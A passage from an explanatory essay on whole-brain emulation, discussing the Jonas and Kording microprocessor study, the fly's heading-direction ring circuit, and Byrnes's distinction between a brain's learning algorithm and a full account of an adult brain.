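The same study is fairly encouraging about copying. The enthusiasts built the simulated chip by tracing wires, without needing to understand its games, and it ran them correctly. But the chip's transistors are simple switches, and engineers already knew how they behaved. The parts of the fly models are less well understood.

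Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, says the aim was to highlight deficiencies in what counts as understanding, which is a narrower claim than that brains can't be understood. Defenders of neuroscience can also argue that a chip is an unfair stand-in for a brain. Each part of a chip does one exact job, so losing a single transistor can stop the whole chip, while a brain loses cells all the time and keeps working. Neuroscientists also usually start with a theory about what a circuit is for, and Jonas and Kording deliberately worked without one.

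The fly's sense of direction shows how much a theory can help. Theorists had proposed that a ring of neurons could track an animal's heading if nearby cells excited each other and distant ones inhibited each other, so that one patch of activity moved around the ring as the animal turned. In 2015 neuroscientists saw such a patch moving in the fly's brain. Minnick and colleagues cite a model of this circuit that works over a wide range of parameters, so an engineer could use the principle without measuring every synapse. However, the function of this circuit was unusually easy to guess, and nobody has an equally clear idea of what most of the human cortex computes.

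The chip also illustrates Byrnes's distinction between the brain's learning algorithm and a full account of an adult brain. The games came on cartridges, and the chip carried out a small set of instructions that is far easier to describe than *Donkey Kong*. But Jonas and Kording's methods didn't reveal those instructions either, so Byrnes's approach probably also needs good guesses about what to look for.
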